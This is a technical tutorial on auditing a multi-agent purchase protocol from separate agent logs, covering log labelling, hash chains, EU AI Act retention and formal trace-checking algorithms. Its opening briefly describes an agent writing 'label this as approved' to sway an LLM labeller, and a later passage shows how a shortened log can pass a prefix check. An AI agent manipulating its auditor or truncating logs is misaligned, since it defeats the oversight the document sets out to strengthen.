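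The auditor can assign the labels using fixed rules, people or another language model. Rules are easy to repeat and inspect, but they fail on unexpected wording. For example, the airline agent's rule would treat "yes, but not that one" as consent. People handle such wording better but are slow. A model can read thousands of messages, but text in those messages may influence its labels. A reviewer agent could write "label this as approved" to pass the audit. Whoever assigns the labels should not see what b did next, because knowing that b paid makes them more likely to read an ambiguous answer as approval.

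Small error rates add up. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong label among 40 events is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. For the seven logged events of an approved purchase, four at b and three at p, the chance is about 7%. Labeling each message once and copying the label to both ends reduces the risk. If the 40 events are the two ends of 20 messages, the chance falls from 33% to 18%.

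Some labelling errors also matter more than others. If the labeller reads r's refusal as "ok" and b went on to pay, the auditor misses a real violation. Reading an approval as "refuse" makes the auditor wrongly accuse b of a violation. Confusing "working" with "submitted" does no harm, since neither is an event in the protocol. A second person should therefore check every approval or refusal that a verdict depends on, even if nobody has time to review the rest.

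There seems to be no published rate at which labellers misread approvals and refusals in agents' logs. The closest evidence is in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, where Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two language models. In free conversation, one model appeared to reach agreement much less often than it really did, because the program reading the dialogues had misjudged some outcomes. Correcting these errors raised its success rate to about 97%. The other model reached 93.3%, and both reached 100% with structured messages. This doesn't provide an error rate per message, but it shows that misread text can distort a result.

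An auditor can measure an automatic labeller's error rate on a random sample that people have labelled carefully. If the labeller gets all of 300 messages right, its true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a record of 40 events still has up to a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Bringing that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 4,000 per event, and showing that would take roughly 12,000 correct labels in a row. For most audits, it takes less work to have agents send a fixed code alongside their text. A2A allows this because a message or a result can contain structured data as well as prose.

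Some messages will remain unclear, such as "Looks fine, but ask finance". The auditor can run the check twice, reading the message as "ok" in one run and "refuse" in the other. If both runs give the same verdict, the ambiguity doesn't matter. Otherwise, the auditor reports that the verdict depends on how the message is read. Each unclear message doubles the number of runs, so ten of them require 1,024.

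### Find out whether anyone has altered the logs

Even perfectly labelled events are weak evidence if an operator could have edited the file. The minimum safeguard is an append-only log, which lets the recorder add entries but not change or delete them. This protects against an ordinary user or a misbehaving agent, but not against an administrator who controls the storage. In the purchase, that administrator works for one of the parties under audit.

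Numbering the entries exposes simple deletions. If b's log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, entry 42 is missing. Ferrando's monitoring software, AgenticRV, numbers events as they arrive, and when it detects a gap in delivery, it marks the affected monitor as out of step instead of letting it continue with outdated information. Auditors can likewise class a log with a gap as holed. They should ask for separate numbering within each purchase, though, because one purchase's entries, taken from a busy day's log, will have gaps in the overall count even if none were deleted.

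Somebody who deletes an entry can also renumber the rest, and a hash chain makes that harder. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a different text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry eₙ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing or deleting an early entry changes every fingerprint after it. An operator could still recompute the whole chain or cut off its end. To detect this, someone the operator doesn't control has to hold a recent fingerprint from before the dispute. For example, b's operator could send the auditor the latest fingerprint every hour. If anyone later changed the entries covered by that fingerprint, the log would no longer match it.

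An operator can also use a hash chain while keeping messages confidential. The operator can put a fingerprint of each message into the chain instead of its text, hand over the event names, and reveal the text only if a dispute arises. Short messages need a random number added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could compute the fingerprints of "ok" and "refuse" and see which one matches.

None of these techniques shows that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If b invents an "ok" from r and logs it immediately, the number and the fingerprint will both be correct. For messages between b and p, each agent's log is an independent check on the other's, provided the two operators don't collude. The only evidence of b's exchange with r is b's own log, unless r signs its messages or a gateway records them.

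When the files arrive, the auditor should compute a fingerprint of each one, keep one copy untouched, and do all filtering and labelling on another. If somebody later disputes a label, both sides can check it against the same original entry.

### What European law requires operators to keep

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. A purchasing agent for office equipment would probably not be covered. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help with monitoring after it goes on the market. The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so other systems' logs could satisfy it without message IDs or a conversation number.

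Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use such systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. An operator may therefore have lawfully deleted the evidence by the time an audit begins a year after a purchase. Article 21 lets authorities, but not private auditors, request logs from providers. A private auditor's access then depends on the contracts between the owners of b, r and p, which should specify the retention period, the fields and the form in which the logs are shared.

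Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. On that timetable, the logging and retention duties do not yet apply in December 2026, so an auditor who needs logs now has to rely on contracts.

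## Remove the unlogged agents and check the rest

Once b's and p's logs are in the form of events, the auditor uses lifeline removal to take r's four events out of the purchase term, then compares the logs with what remains. r's events have to be removed because there is no log to match them with. In the original term, p?clear can happen only after r!clear, so a check that required r!clear to appear in a log would reject every approved purchase, including the proper ones.

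### Delete the events and keep the structure

Mahe and colleagues define removal, written rmv, as a function that turns one term into another. If H is the set of agents to remove, and i and j are any terms, then:

```
rmv(∅)            = ∅
rmv(event)        = ∅ if the event's agent is in H,
                    otherwise the event itself
rmv(strict(i, j)) = strict(rmv(i), rmv(j))
                    and likewise for seq, par and alt
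rmv(loop_S(i))    = loop_S(rmv(i))
                    and likewise for loop_W and loop_P
```

The function is recursive, meaning that it handles a large term by handling its parts, until it reaches single events. Only there does anything change. With H = {r}, the four events at r become ∅:

```
seq( strict(b!ask, ∅),
     alt( seq( strict(∅, b?ok),
          seq( strict(∅, p?clear),
          seq( strict(b!pay, p?pay),
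               strict(p!paid, b?paid) ) ) ),
          strict(∅, b?refuse) ) )
```

If one side of a strict, seq or par is ∅, the other side permits the same logs on its own, so the term can be shortened:

```
seq( b!ask,
     alt( seq( b?ok,
          seq( p?clear,
          seq( strict(b!pay, p?pay),
               strict(p!paid, b?paid) ) ) ),
          b?refuse ) )
```

The purchase now has eight events instead of twelve, five at b and three at p.

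Removing r deletes only r's own events, so the term still contains b!ask without a matching receive and p?clear without a matching send. These two events are the auditor's evidence about r. Deleting every message to or from r would leave only "pay" and "paid", and that protocol would accept a payment that nobody had approved.

The alt also remains, with b?ok and p?clear in one branch and b?refuse in the other. It links the two logs, because b cannot receive a refusal and p a clearance in the same purchase.

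Shortening an alt takes some care. Suppose the auditor has only p's log and removes both b and r. Nothing is left of the refused branch, and the term becomes

```
alt( seq( p?clear, seq( p?pay, p!paid ) ), ∅ )
```

The ∅ has to stay here because it represents a refused purchase, in which p receives nothing. Without it, a complete but empty log from p would fail the check.

Removing agents one at a time, in any order, gives the same term as removing them together. So if p's operator withdraws its log during the audit, the auditor can remove p from the eight-event term, leaving b's five events. If r's log is found later, the auditor needs the original term again.

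### Why the reduced protocol is neither too strict nor too loose

Deleting part of a protocol could easily change what the rest of it permits. Mahe and colleagues prove that lifeline removal does not. Let M(i) be the set of multi-traces that a term i accepts. When applied to such a set, rmv simply deletes the logs of the agents in H from every multi-trace. Then, for every term i and every choice of H:

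M(rmv(i)) = rmv(M(i))

The left side is the list of logs that the protocol term accepts after r is removed from it. The right side is the list of logs that the full protocol accepts, with r's logs discarded. The two lists are the same. For the purchase, they contain two pairs of logs, one from an approved purchase and one from a refused purchase.

An auditor needs the equation in both directions. If all three agents completed a permitted run, their logs without r's are on the right-hand list and therefore also on the left-hand list, so r's missing log cannot cause a false alarm. Conversely, for every pair of logs on the left-hand list, at least one possible log from r would complete a multi-trace of the full protocol, although r may have done something else.

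The proof uses induction on the structure of the term. It shows that the equation holds for the smallest terms and that every operator preserves it. For ∅, both sides contain only the empty multi-trace. For a single event at r, the left side is M(∅), and removing r's log on the right removes the event, so both sides again contain only the empty multi-trace. A single event at b or p stays on both sides.

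Now suppose the equation already holds for i and j, and consider strict(i, j). With ";" for appending multi-traces agent by agent, the argument takes five steps:

```
M(rmv(strict(i, j)))
  = M(strict(rmv(i), rmv(j)))     definition of removal
  = M(rmv(i)) ; M(rmv(j))         meaning of strict
  = rmv(M(i)) ; rmv(M(j))         the equation for i and j
  = rmv(M(i) ; M(j))              appending works agent by agent
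  = rmv(M(strict(i, j)))          meaning of strict
```

The fourth step is the important one. Appending two pieces of b's log does not involve r's log, so the result is the same whether we remove r's log before or after. The same holds for seq, which has the same meaning as strict for separate logs, and for par, which interleaves each agent's events separately. For alt, the program only combines two sets. A loop repeats one of these operations, so the argument applies to each round.

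This proof does not depend on what kind of program the agents are, so it holds for language-model agents as well as message brokers, provided the events are correct.

The equation also holds only for separate logs. Without r, the eight-event term does not require b!ask to come before p?clear. This makes no difference for separate logs, which do not record that order. But if b and p shared a clock, the reduced term would accept an order that the full protocol forbids.

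### Why logs that end early need a different check

So far the logs of b and p have been complete. If either may have ended early, the check should test whether the logs could be extended to a finished run. Mahe and colleagues show why it is not enough to rebuild one global order, event by event, and allow it to stop before the protocol is finished.

The problem is the same one the 2020 algorithm could not handle, a log that records a message's receipt but not its sending. In every global order that contains p?pay, b!pay comes earlier, but if b's recorder stops before logging b!pay, the auditor will get p?pay without it.

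The problem grows with the size of the protocol. In an approved purchase, b's log can stop at five points, counting before the first event and after the last, and p's can stop at four. Of the 20 possible pairs of logs, only 11 match the beginning of a global order that the eight-event term permits. The simple approach would report the other nine as violations, even though only the recording was at fault.

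Mahe and colleagues handle missing events with lifeline removal. This avoids guessing at the events, which would make the search consider many possible additions. As soon as the search has used up an agent's log, it removes that agent from the remaining protocol, so that no other event has to wait for it. It treats an agent with no log as one whose log ran out before the search began.

### How the search works

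At every point, the search keeps track of what remains of the protocol and what remains of the logs. It has three rules:

- Execute: if the first remaining event in some log can happen next in the protocol, delete it from the log and carry it out in the protocol.
- Remove: if an agent has no events left in its log, remove the agent from the protocol and from the multi-trace.
- Accept: if no log has any events left, accept.

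The operators determine which events can happen next. In par(i, j), the next event can come from either side. In alt(i, j), the first event can come from either side, but carrying it out discards the other side. In strict(i, j), an event in j can happen only once i can end. In seq(i, j), an event in j can happen unless i still requires an event at the same agent.

When the search carries out an event from the second part of a seq first, it must also discard anything in the first part that would now come too late. *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions (long version)* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2020) calls this pruning. For example, with r removed, the term that allows b to repeat its request begins with b!ask and a loop in which b may send "ask" again. Once the search carries out b?ok, which comes after the loop, it deletes the loop, because b may no longer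 repeat the request. Carrying out p?clear would leave the loop in place, since the loop contains no events at p.

Sometimes the search must try several options to find one that fits the logs. In the message-broker protocol that Mahe and colleagues use as their main example, a publisher may send messages both before and after a subscriber registers. Suppose the publisher's log contains one message, the broker's log contains only the subscription, and the subscriber is unlogged. If the search places the message before the subscription, it fails, because the broker's log would have to show the message first. It can fit both logs by placing the message after the subscription. In that case, the broker's recording stopped before the message arrived.

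A path is a dead end if every remaining agent still has events in its log but none of their first events can happen next. The search then goes back and tries another option. The logs pass if at least one path leads to acceptance and fail only if every path is a dead end.

Mahe and colleagues prove that the search accepts a set of logs if and only if those logs form a multi-prefix of a multi-trace that the protocol accepts. The proof relies on the removal theorem. An empty log is compatible with any behaviour by its agent, so removing that agent doesn't change the answer. If every remaining agent still has events in its log, the next action in any finished run that fits the logs must be the first event left in the acting agent's log, so the search can find it and carry it out. Without removal, the next action might belong to an agent whose recording had already stopped, and the search could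 not find it in any log.

The search also always ends. Mahe and colleagues measure the remaining work as the number of events left in the logs plus the number of agents left, plus one. Executing an event or removing an agent lowers this total. For a purchase with seven logged events and two logged agents, the total starts at ten, so no path can exceed ten steps. Loops in the protocol cannot make a path endless, because the search must use up a logged event to enter a new round. Each step also has a finite number of options, although large protocols can have enough paths to make the search slow.

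When several agents have empty logs, the search can remove them all at once before executing anything else. This cannot turn a pass into a failure, because if any path led to acceptance before the removal, at least one still does afterward.

The theorem covers the algorithm, but HIBOU, the program that implements it, can still contain mistakes. To test HIBOU, Mahe and colleagues translated logic problems into protocols and logs, so that the logs would pass exactly when the problem had a solution. They compared HIBOU's results with those of Varisat, a program that solves such problems, and concluded that the results supported the correctness of their implementation.

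### The exact check for complete logs

For logs known to be complete, the auditor can use Mahe and colleagues' stricter algorithm from 2020. It executes events by the same rule but never removes an agent during the search. When the logs run out, it accepts only if the remaining protocol is allowed to stop. The term ∅ can stop, and so can a loop, because it may run zero more times. A single event cannot stop, because it still has to happen. An alt can stop if either side can, while strict, seq and par can stop only if both sides can.

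This algorithm requires a log from every agent in the term, so the auditor first removes r and then runs the exact check on the eight-event term. By the removal theorem, a pass means that b, r and p could have completed a permitted run that left exactly these logs at b and p.

| | Exact check | Prefix check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | known to be complete | may have ended early |
| Agents without any log | remove before the search | remove before or during the search |
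| Agents whose logs run out | keep in the protocol | remove from the protocol |
| When all logs are empty | accept if the protocol may stop | accept |

Mahe and colleagues give a written proof for the prefix check. For the exact check, *A small-step approach to multitrace checking against interactions* (Mahe, 2020) also gives definitions and lemmas for the proof assistant Coq. One of these lemmas, that two global orders that leave the same logs must be identical, is false as stated, because the approved purchase has six global orders that all leave the same logs. Coq cannot have proved this lemma from sound assumptions, so the Coq version deserves less confidence than the label "machine-checked" suggests. The exact check doesn't need the lemma, because the logs pass as soon as the search finds one order that fits.

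### Four records worked by hand

Four records from the purchase show how the checks work. For each, the auditor has logs from b and p but not from r.

| Record | Log at b | Log at p | Prefix check | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, b?paid | p?clear, p?pay, p!paid | pass | pass |
| R2 | b!ask, b!pay, b?paid | p?pay, p!paid | fail | fail |
| R3 | b!ask, b?refuse | p?clear | fail | fail |
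| R4 | b!ask | p?clear, p?pay, p!paid | pass | fail |

R1 is an ordinary approved purchase. One successful path through the search is:

| Event carried out | What remains of the protocol |
|---|---|
| b!ask | alt( seq(b?ok, seq(p?clear, seq(strict(b!pay, p?pay), strict(p!paid, b?paid)))), b?refuse ) |
| b?ok | seq(p?clear, seq(strict(b!pay, p?pay), strict(p!paid, b?paid))) |
| p?clear | seq(strict(b!pay, p?pay), strict(p!paid, b?paid)) |
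| b!pay | seq(p?pay, strict(p!paid, b?paid)) |
| p?pay | strict(p!paid, b?paid) |
| p!paid | b?paid |
| b?paid | ∅ |

After p!paid, p's log is empty, so the prefix check removes p. This leaves the protocol unchanged, because only b?paid remains. Both checks pass, since the logs are empty and ∅ can stop. The search could also have carried out p?clear before b?ok, or even before b!ask, and reached the same result.

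In R2, b pays without any record of approval, and p takes the money without any record of clearance. The search can only start with b!ask, because p?pay has to wait for p?clear. The next events in the logs are then b!pay, which has to wait for b?ok, and p?pay, which has to wait for both p?clear and b!pay. Neither log is empty, so the search cannot remove an agent. It has no other path to try, so R2 fails.

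Longer recordings would not help, because the prefix check allows for missing events only at the end of a log, and these belong in the middle. Each log in R2 would also fail by itself, so here the auditor could have found the problem without comparing the logs.

That would not work for R3. By itself, b's log shows an ordinary refused purchase, and p's log could be the beginning of an approved one. The search has three possible paths:

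- It carries out b!ask and b?refuse. This selects the refused branch, which leaves nothing for p?clear to match.
- It carries out b!ask and p?clear. This selects the approved branch, where b must receive "ok" and cannot receive "refuse".
- It carries out p?clear first and then b!ask. The approved branch is again the only one left, and b?refuse does not fit.

All three are dead ends, so R3 fails. No possible log from r could reconcile the other two. Without seeing any of r's records, the auditor has found an inconsistency in a purchase that went through r, though the check does not identify who caused it.

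In R4, p's log shows a complete payment, but b's log ends after the request. The prefix check carries out b!ask, finds that b's log is empty and removes b. What remains is

```
alt( seq( p?clear, seq( p?pay, p!paid ) ), ∅ )
```

The three events at p now fit one after another, and R4 passes. If b's recorder stopped after the first event, b could still have received "ok", sent "pay" and received "paid". If the search had kept b in the protocol, it could not have got past p?pay, because b!pay is missing from the log.

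### What proof of a complete log is worth

Now suppose b's operator can show that the recorder at b ran throughout the purchase and missed nothing. The events in R4 are the same, but a gap in b's log can no longer explain them. If b did nothing after sending "ask", it cannot have sent the payment that p received. The exact check fails because it is not allowed to remove b, and p?pay requires an earlier b!pay, which R4 does not contain.

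Proof that a log is complete is therefore evidence in its own right. It tells the auditor that certain events did not happen, whereas a log that may have ended early provides no information about what came after its last entry. For the purchase, it is easy to count how much difference this makes:

| Logs known to be complete | Pairs of logs that pass |
|---|---|
| neither | 21 |
| p's only | 8 |
| b's only | 5 |
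| both | 2 |

The 21 pairs in the first row are the 20 possible beginnings of an approved purchase and the finished refusal. The other beginnings of a refused purchase are already among the 20. If the auditor can get proof that a log is complete for only one agent, proof for b rules out more possibilities. It also settles R4, which would still pass if only p's log were known to be complete.

To check a mixture of complete and possibly incomplete logs, the auditor does not need a new algorithm. It is enough to add an artificial event, b!end, to the end of b's log and to the protocol:

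seq(reduced purchase, b!end)

Weak sequencing puts b!end after all of b's other events but does not make p wait for it. The prefix check can accept a log of b that contains b!end only if b has finished its whole part, while p's log may still end early. The correctness theorem still applies because the new protocol is an ordinary term. For R4, the search gets stuck after b!ask and p?clear. It cannot carry out b!end, because b still has to receive "ok", or p?pay, because b has not sent "pay".

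A log can be complete even if the purchase was never finished. If r never answers, b's log will contain only b!ask, and it will fail the exact check even if p's log is empty and nobody paid anything. The failure alone does not distinguish this harmless case from R4. If the owners agree that a request may go unanswered, the protocol's choice between approval and refusal should include a third option, ∅. The unanswered request then passes, but R4 still fails.

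The difference between the checks also gives operators a reason to hand over less of their logs. Suppose b sends "pay" without waiting for approval, and r's "ok" arrives afterwards. The full log at b is b!ask, b!pay, b?ok, b?paid, which fails both checks. If b's operator cuts the log off after b!ask and claims that the recorder stopped, the auditor receives R4, which passes the prefix check. An hourly fingerprint that covers the deleted entries would expose the cut. Without such evidence, the auditor cannot tell whether the recorder failed or someone shortened the log.

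The prefix check can accept many altered records even when nobody has deliberately cut the logs short. Mahe and colleagues tested altered logs using 100 random protocols, with logs that might have ended early. About 89% of the records with an inserted event failed, as did about 28% of those with two events swapped. When one agent's log came from another run, only 616 of 23,114 records failed, or less than 3%. The remaining records still matched the beginning of some permitted run, so accepting them was correct. Random protocols may be looser than a carefully written purchase protocol, but an auditor should not rely on a prefix check to detect a log supplied from a different purchase.

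## Deal with late starts, shared clocks, holes and long searches

The checks so far assume that every log starts on time and has no gaps in the middle, and that b and p keep separate clocks. Any of these assumptions can fail in real logs, and a large protocol can make the search too slow to finish. An auditor can work around each problem, but the verdict is usually weaker or less certain as a result.

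### Logs that start late

In this example, b's operator switches on the recorder only after r's approval has arrived, and p's recorder stops just before p confirms the payment:

| Agent | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| b | b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, b?paid | b!pay, b?paid |
| p | p?clear, p?pay, p!paid | p?clear, p?pay |

The purchase followed the protocol, but it fails the prefix check. The search can match p?clear, but it then cannot match b!pay, because b!ask and b?ok must come first and are not in b's log. The search cannot remove b either, because b's log still has entries.

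In the terms of *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models*, b's log is a slice. A local trace t′ is a slice of a complete trace t if

t = t₋ · t′ · t₊

where t₋ is the missing beginning and t₊ the missing end. Either can be empty, and each agent's recording can start and stop independently of the others. Within a recording, however, nothing may be missing.

To check slices, the algorithm in *Tooling* simulates the missing events. Simulating an event means carrying it out in the protocol without crossing off an entry in a log. The search may do this only outside the agent's recorded period, which means before it has matched the first entry in that agent's log or after it has matched the last. An unlogged agent has no recorded period, so the search can simulate r's events at any time, and the auditor can leave r in the protocol. The example then passes:

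| Events, in order | What the search does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| b!ask, r?ask, r!ok, b?ok, r!clear | simulates them | b's recording has not started, and r has no log |
| p?clear, b!pay, p?pay | matches them | they are next in the logs |
| p!paid | simulates it | p's log has run out |
| b?paid | matches it | it is next in b's log |

From four log entries, the search has reconstructed all ten events of an approved purchase.

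Sometimes the search has to simulate an event even though a log entry would fit it. Suppose an agent sends the same message twice, and its log starts between the two sendings. If the search matches the logged message to the first sending, it can't account for the second, because it can't simulate that agent's events once the recorded period has begun. The search therefore has to try both matching the entry and simulating the event.

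The simulated events are only a possible explanation. In the example, b's log would look the same if b had never received an approval.

Allowing for late starts weakens the check. If both logs in the purchase may be slices, 79 pairs of logs pass, compared with 21 when only the ends may be missing and 2 when both logs are complete. In R2, where b paid without approval and p took the money without clearance, deleting one entry, b!ask, makes the logs pass, because both then look like recordings that began just before the payment. An auditor should ask for evidence of a late start, such as the recorder's start-up message.

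If the auditor knows that b's log started on time, the artificial event b!end has a useful counterpart. Put b!start at the beginning of b's log and of the protocol:

seq(b!start, purchase)

b's part of the protocol begins with b!start, so a log that contains b!start cannot be missing its beginning. If b!start is in the log, R2 fails even after somebody has deleted b!ask.

### Why loops can make the verdict inconclusive

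A loop may run any number of times, so a search that simulates events could repeat it forever. *Tooling* prevents this by limiting how much the search may simulate before it has to match a log entry. One limit is the depth of nested loops. If the protocol has loops but no loop contains another, the search may start only one round between matches. The other limit is the number of events outside loops. Both limits reset after every match, so a longer log does not need higher limits.

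Every "Pass" verdict is still correct under these limits. But the search may stop before it has simulated enough events to explain a proper log, so if it finds no explanation, the verdict is "Inconclusive" instead of "Fail".

The limits worked well in a small test. *Tooling* cut permitted records of a mostly sequential protocol in every possible way, and the algorithm recognised all 7,996 slices. A second protocol had more choices and more events that could happen in parallel. Its records were longer, with up to 30 rounds of the loops, and the test used random slices at least a third as long as the original record. The algorithm recognised most of these slices but returned "Inconclusive" for a few.

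One of the cases it misses involves an agent with several requests open at once. In the purchase, a simplified version would be:

loop_P( seq( b!ask, b?ok ) )

If b sends three requests before its recorder starts, its log may contain only b?ok, b?ok, b?ok. The protocol permits this, but the search would have to simulate three requests in a row to explain it, and the limit allows only one. Once the search has matched the first b?ok, it is inside b's recorded period and cannot simulate another request, so the verdict is inconclusive even though b followed the protocol.

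The auditor can repeat such a check with a higher limit. *Tooling* suggests multiplying the loop depth by the number of log entries and using the result as one limit for the whole search. With that limit, the check would recognise all the missed examples in the paper, but the search can become exponentially larger. If the auditor learns that the logs did start on time, the prefix check is better because its failures are conclusive.

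For a protocol without loops, such as the original purchase, an inconclusive verdict amounts to a failure. *Tooling* does not state this, but it follows from the definitions. Without loops, the limit equals the largest number of events that the rest of the protocol could still require. Each simulated event lowers that number by at least one, so the protocol runs out of events before the limit can stop the search, and the search tries every possible explanation. The HIBOU program will still print its weaker verdict. This reasoning does not hold if the auditor has lowered the limit by hand.

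### When two agents share a clock

If one recorder logs both b and p, their combined log shows the order of events across the two agents, but removing r from the protocol discards part of that evidence. Consider this combined log:

p?clear, b!ask, b?ok, b!pay, p?pay, p!paid, b?paid

Here p received the clearance before b had asked for approval. The full protocol forbids this, because r sends "clear" only after it has received "ask". The chain from b to p runs entirely through r:

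b!ask → r?ask → r!ok → r!clear → p?clear

Once the auditor deletes r's three events, nothing connects the two ends of the chain. The reduced term places b!ask above p?clear, but only with weak sequencing, so the combined log passes.

This example is a derivation from the definitions. It does not contradict the removal theorem, which covers only separate logs.

Simulation keeps the order because r stays in the protocol. To match p?clear, the search must first simulate b!ask, r?ask and r!clear, in that order. It can simulate b!ask if the recording may have started late. But the log later contains another b!ask, and the protocol allows only one. The search therefore finds no explanation, and since the protocol has no loops, the auditor can treat this as a failure.

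The difference is small in the purchase example. For an approved run, the full protocol allows p?clear at three places in the combined log: after b!ask, after b?ok or after b!pay. Removing r also allows it before b!ask. Removal would discard much more of the ordering of events in a protocol where most messages pass through one unlogged coordinator, so the auditor should prefer simulation for such a protocol whenever the remaining agents share a clock.

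A shared clock also lets the auditor enforce the company policy that p must have the clearance before b pays. Strict and weak sequencing had the same effect with separate logs, but with a combined log, putting "strict" between the two messages makes the check reject a run in which b pays first.

Clocks on different machines can sometimes serve the same purpose. *Distributed monitoring of timed properties*, by Henry, Jéron and colleagues, assumes that every clock stays within a known error ε of a reference clock. An event stamped t then happened between t − ε and t + ε, so the order of two events on different machines is certain only if their stamps are more than 2ε apart. For example, if each clock may be off by one second and p stamped "clear" three seconds before b stamped "ask", the clearance came first. If the stamps were only a second and a half apart, either event could have come first.

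Henry and colleagues designed their method for monitors that exchange events while the system runs. Each monitor keeps every order of events that fits the timestamps and bases its verdict on all of them. An offline auditor can do the same by merging the logs in every order the timestamps allow and checking each result. If every merged log fails the check, the purchase broke the protocol whatever the exact times were. If only some fail, the clocks are not accurate enough to decide. The number of possible orders grows quickly when many events are close together, so this is practical only for short stretches of a log.

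### Holes in the middle of a log

Neither the prefix check nor the slice check can handle a hole. Suppose b's entries for a purchase have the numbers 1, 3 and 4, and read b!ask, b!pay and b?paid. Entry 2 is missing. The log at p is complete and shows an approved purchase. The result depends on what the auditor does about the gap:

| Treatment of b's log | Result |
|---|---|
| ignore the gap | fail |
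| keep only the entry before it and use the prefix check | pass |
| keep only the entries after it and use the slice check | pass |
| make b?ok optional in the protocol | pass |
| try every event of b in the gap | pass with b?ok, fail with the others |

If we ignore the gap, we blame b for a fault in the recorder. Cutting the log at the gap cannot cause a false alarm, but it discards good evidence.

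*Tooling* describes how to adapt a trace expression, the formalism for multi-agent protocols introduced earlier, to the channels a monitor can observe by removing unobservable events or making them optional. To make b?ok optional in an interaction, the auditor would replace it with alt(b?ok, ∅). This suits a gateway that regularly misses r's answers. But the changed protocol accepts a payment without approval even in a log with no hole, so the auditor should use it only for logs with a documented hole.

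Trying every possible event for a missing entry gives the most informative result. The protocol has five events at b, so one missing entry takes five runs of the check, and three would take 125. With one entry missing, only b?ok leads to a pass, so the auditor can report that the log fits the protocol only if the missing entry was an approval. The missing entry might also have been something the labelling rules discard, such as a status update, in which case the log fails. If the numbering does not show how many entries are missing, the auditor cannot list all the possibilities this way.

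Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022), in *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps*, automate a similar procedure and attach probabilities to it. They also assume each gap stands for exactly one event. At each gap, a monitor creates a branch for every event the protocol allows there. When it observes the next event, it drops the branches in which that event could not follow. If no branch is left, the monitor reports a violation and gives compliance a probability of 0. Otherwise, it adds up the probabilities of the remaining branches.

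Suppose the purchase protocol gives approval a probability of 0.9 and refusal 0.1. At the gap, the monitor keeps both possibilities. The next entry, b!pay, rules out refusal, so the monitor infers that the missing event was b?ok and reports 0.9.

The monitor considers only events that the protocol allows, so this result does not mean there is a 90% chance that b had approval. It leaves out the possibility that r refused and b paid anyway. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that gaps can hide violations, in some protocols forever. To estimate the chance of a violation, the auditor would also need to know how often b ignores a refusal, but the audit is meant to establish b's conduct in the first place. If r refuses one request in ten and b pays after half of those refusals, about 5% of the logs with this gap followed by a payment come from unapproved purchases, while none do if b never ignores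 a refusal.

The reported number can also be low when nothing is wrong. In an example by Ancona and colleagues, the four agents Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dave each have a monitor. After a gap, Bob's monitor observes a message to Charlie and infers which event is missing. It multiplies the missing event's probability, 0.7, by that of the observed message, 0.6, to get 0.42, although the observed message is not in doubt. The other monitors report 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for the same run. The paper does not settle how to combine the four numbers, but suggests taking the smallest, the largest or a weighted average. It also proposes discarding branches below a chosen threshold to find errors sooner. That would be risky in an audit, because a long, unusual run that follows the protocol could fall below the threshold.

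Splitting the work among several monitors saves time. In tests on sets of 300 simulated traces with varying shares of gaps, the slowest case took a single monitor about 1,727 seconds and several monitors about 3 seconds. However, all the monitors must register each gap at the same moment, which Ancona and colleagues call a serious limitation, and they had not tried the method on a real system. An auditor who collects the logs afterwards does not need several monitors and can explore one branch at a time to save memory.

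Two records of the same agent can also disagree, as when a gateway recorded an "ok" for b that is missing from b's own log. Henry and colleagues mention an earlier monitor that handles failures and lost messages, but it assumes accurate clocks. In an offline audit, the simplest approach is to run the check once with the disputed event and once without it. If the verdicts differ, the auditor has to find out which record is right before drawing a conclusion about b.

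### Why some searches take too long

The prefix check is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the protocol and the logs. Mahe and colleagues prove the check is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into protocols and logs. Any polynomial-time algorithm for the prefix check would therefore also solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

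A 3SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause names three variables, some of them negated, and at least one of the three has to hold. Take these two clauses:

- x or y or z
- (not x) or y or (not z)

The translation creates one agent per clause, c1 and c2. Each agent's log contains a single entry, the receipt of a message m. The protocol contains one choice per variable. If x is true, clause 1 holds, so the first branch for x contains c1?m. If x is false, clause 2 holds, so the other branch contains c2?m. The variable y satisfies both clauses when it is true and neither when it is false, and z works like x:

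```
seq( alt( c1?m, c2?m ),
     seq( alt( seq( c1?m, c2?m ), ∅ ),
          alt( c1?m, c2?m ) ) )
```

Choosing a branch for each variable is the same as choosing its value. The log at c1 fits only if one of these choices produced c1?m, which means clause 1 holds. The same is true of c2 and clause 2. So the logs pass exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. If more than one variable's value makes a clause true, its agent receives m more than once, but the prefix check accepts a log with only the first receipt.

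This example has only eight combinations of values, and six of them work, but each additional variable doubles the number of combinations. The proof uses a new agent for every clause and a new choice for every variable, so it rules out a guarantee that large protocols with many agents and many choices are easy to check. It does not show that a small protocol like the purchase is hard to check.

### Two ways to shorten the search

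Mahe and colleagues reduce the work with two techniques, and prove that neither changes the verdict. The first, partial order reduction, applies when several log entries could come next. The search would normally try them in every order, but it can commit to one straight away if that entry fits the protocol in only one place. To check this, the search removes every agent except the entry's own from the protocol and counts the places where the entry could come next.

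In R3, b's log shows a refusal and p's log shows a clearance. The search originally had to follow three paths to a dead end, but with partial order reduction it needs only one. It commits to b!ask and then b?refuse, since each fits in only one place, and then finds that p?clear does not fit. In the message-broker protocol, the publisher's message could go before or after the subscription, but the subscription has only one possible place. The search therefore matches the subscription first, which leaves only the correct place for the message.

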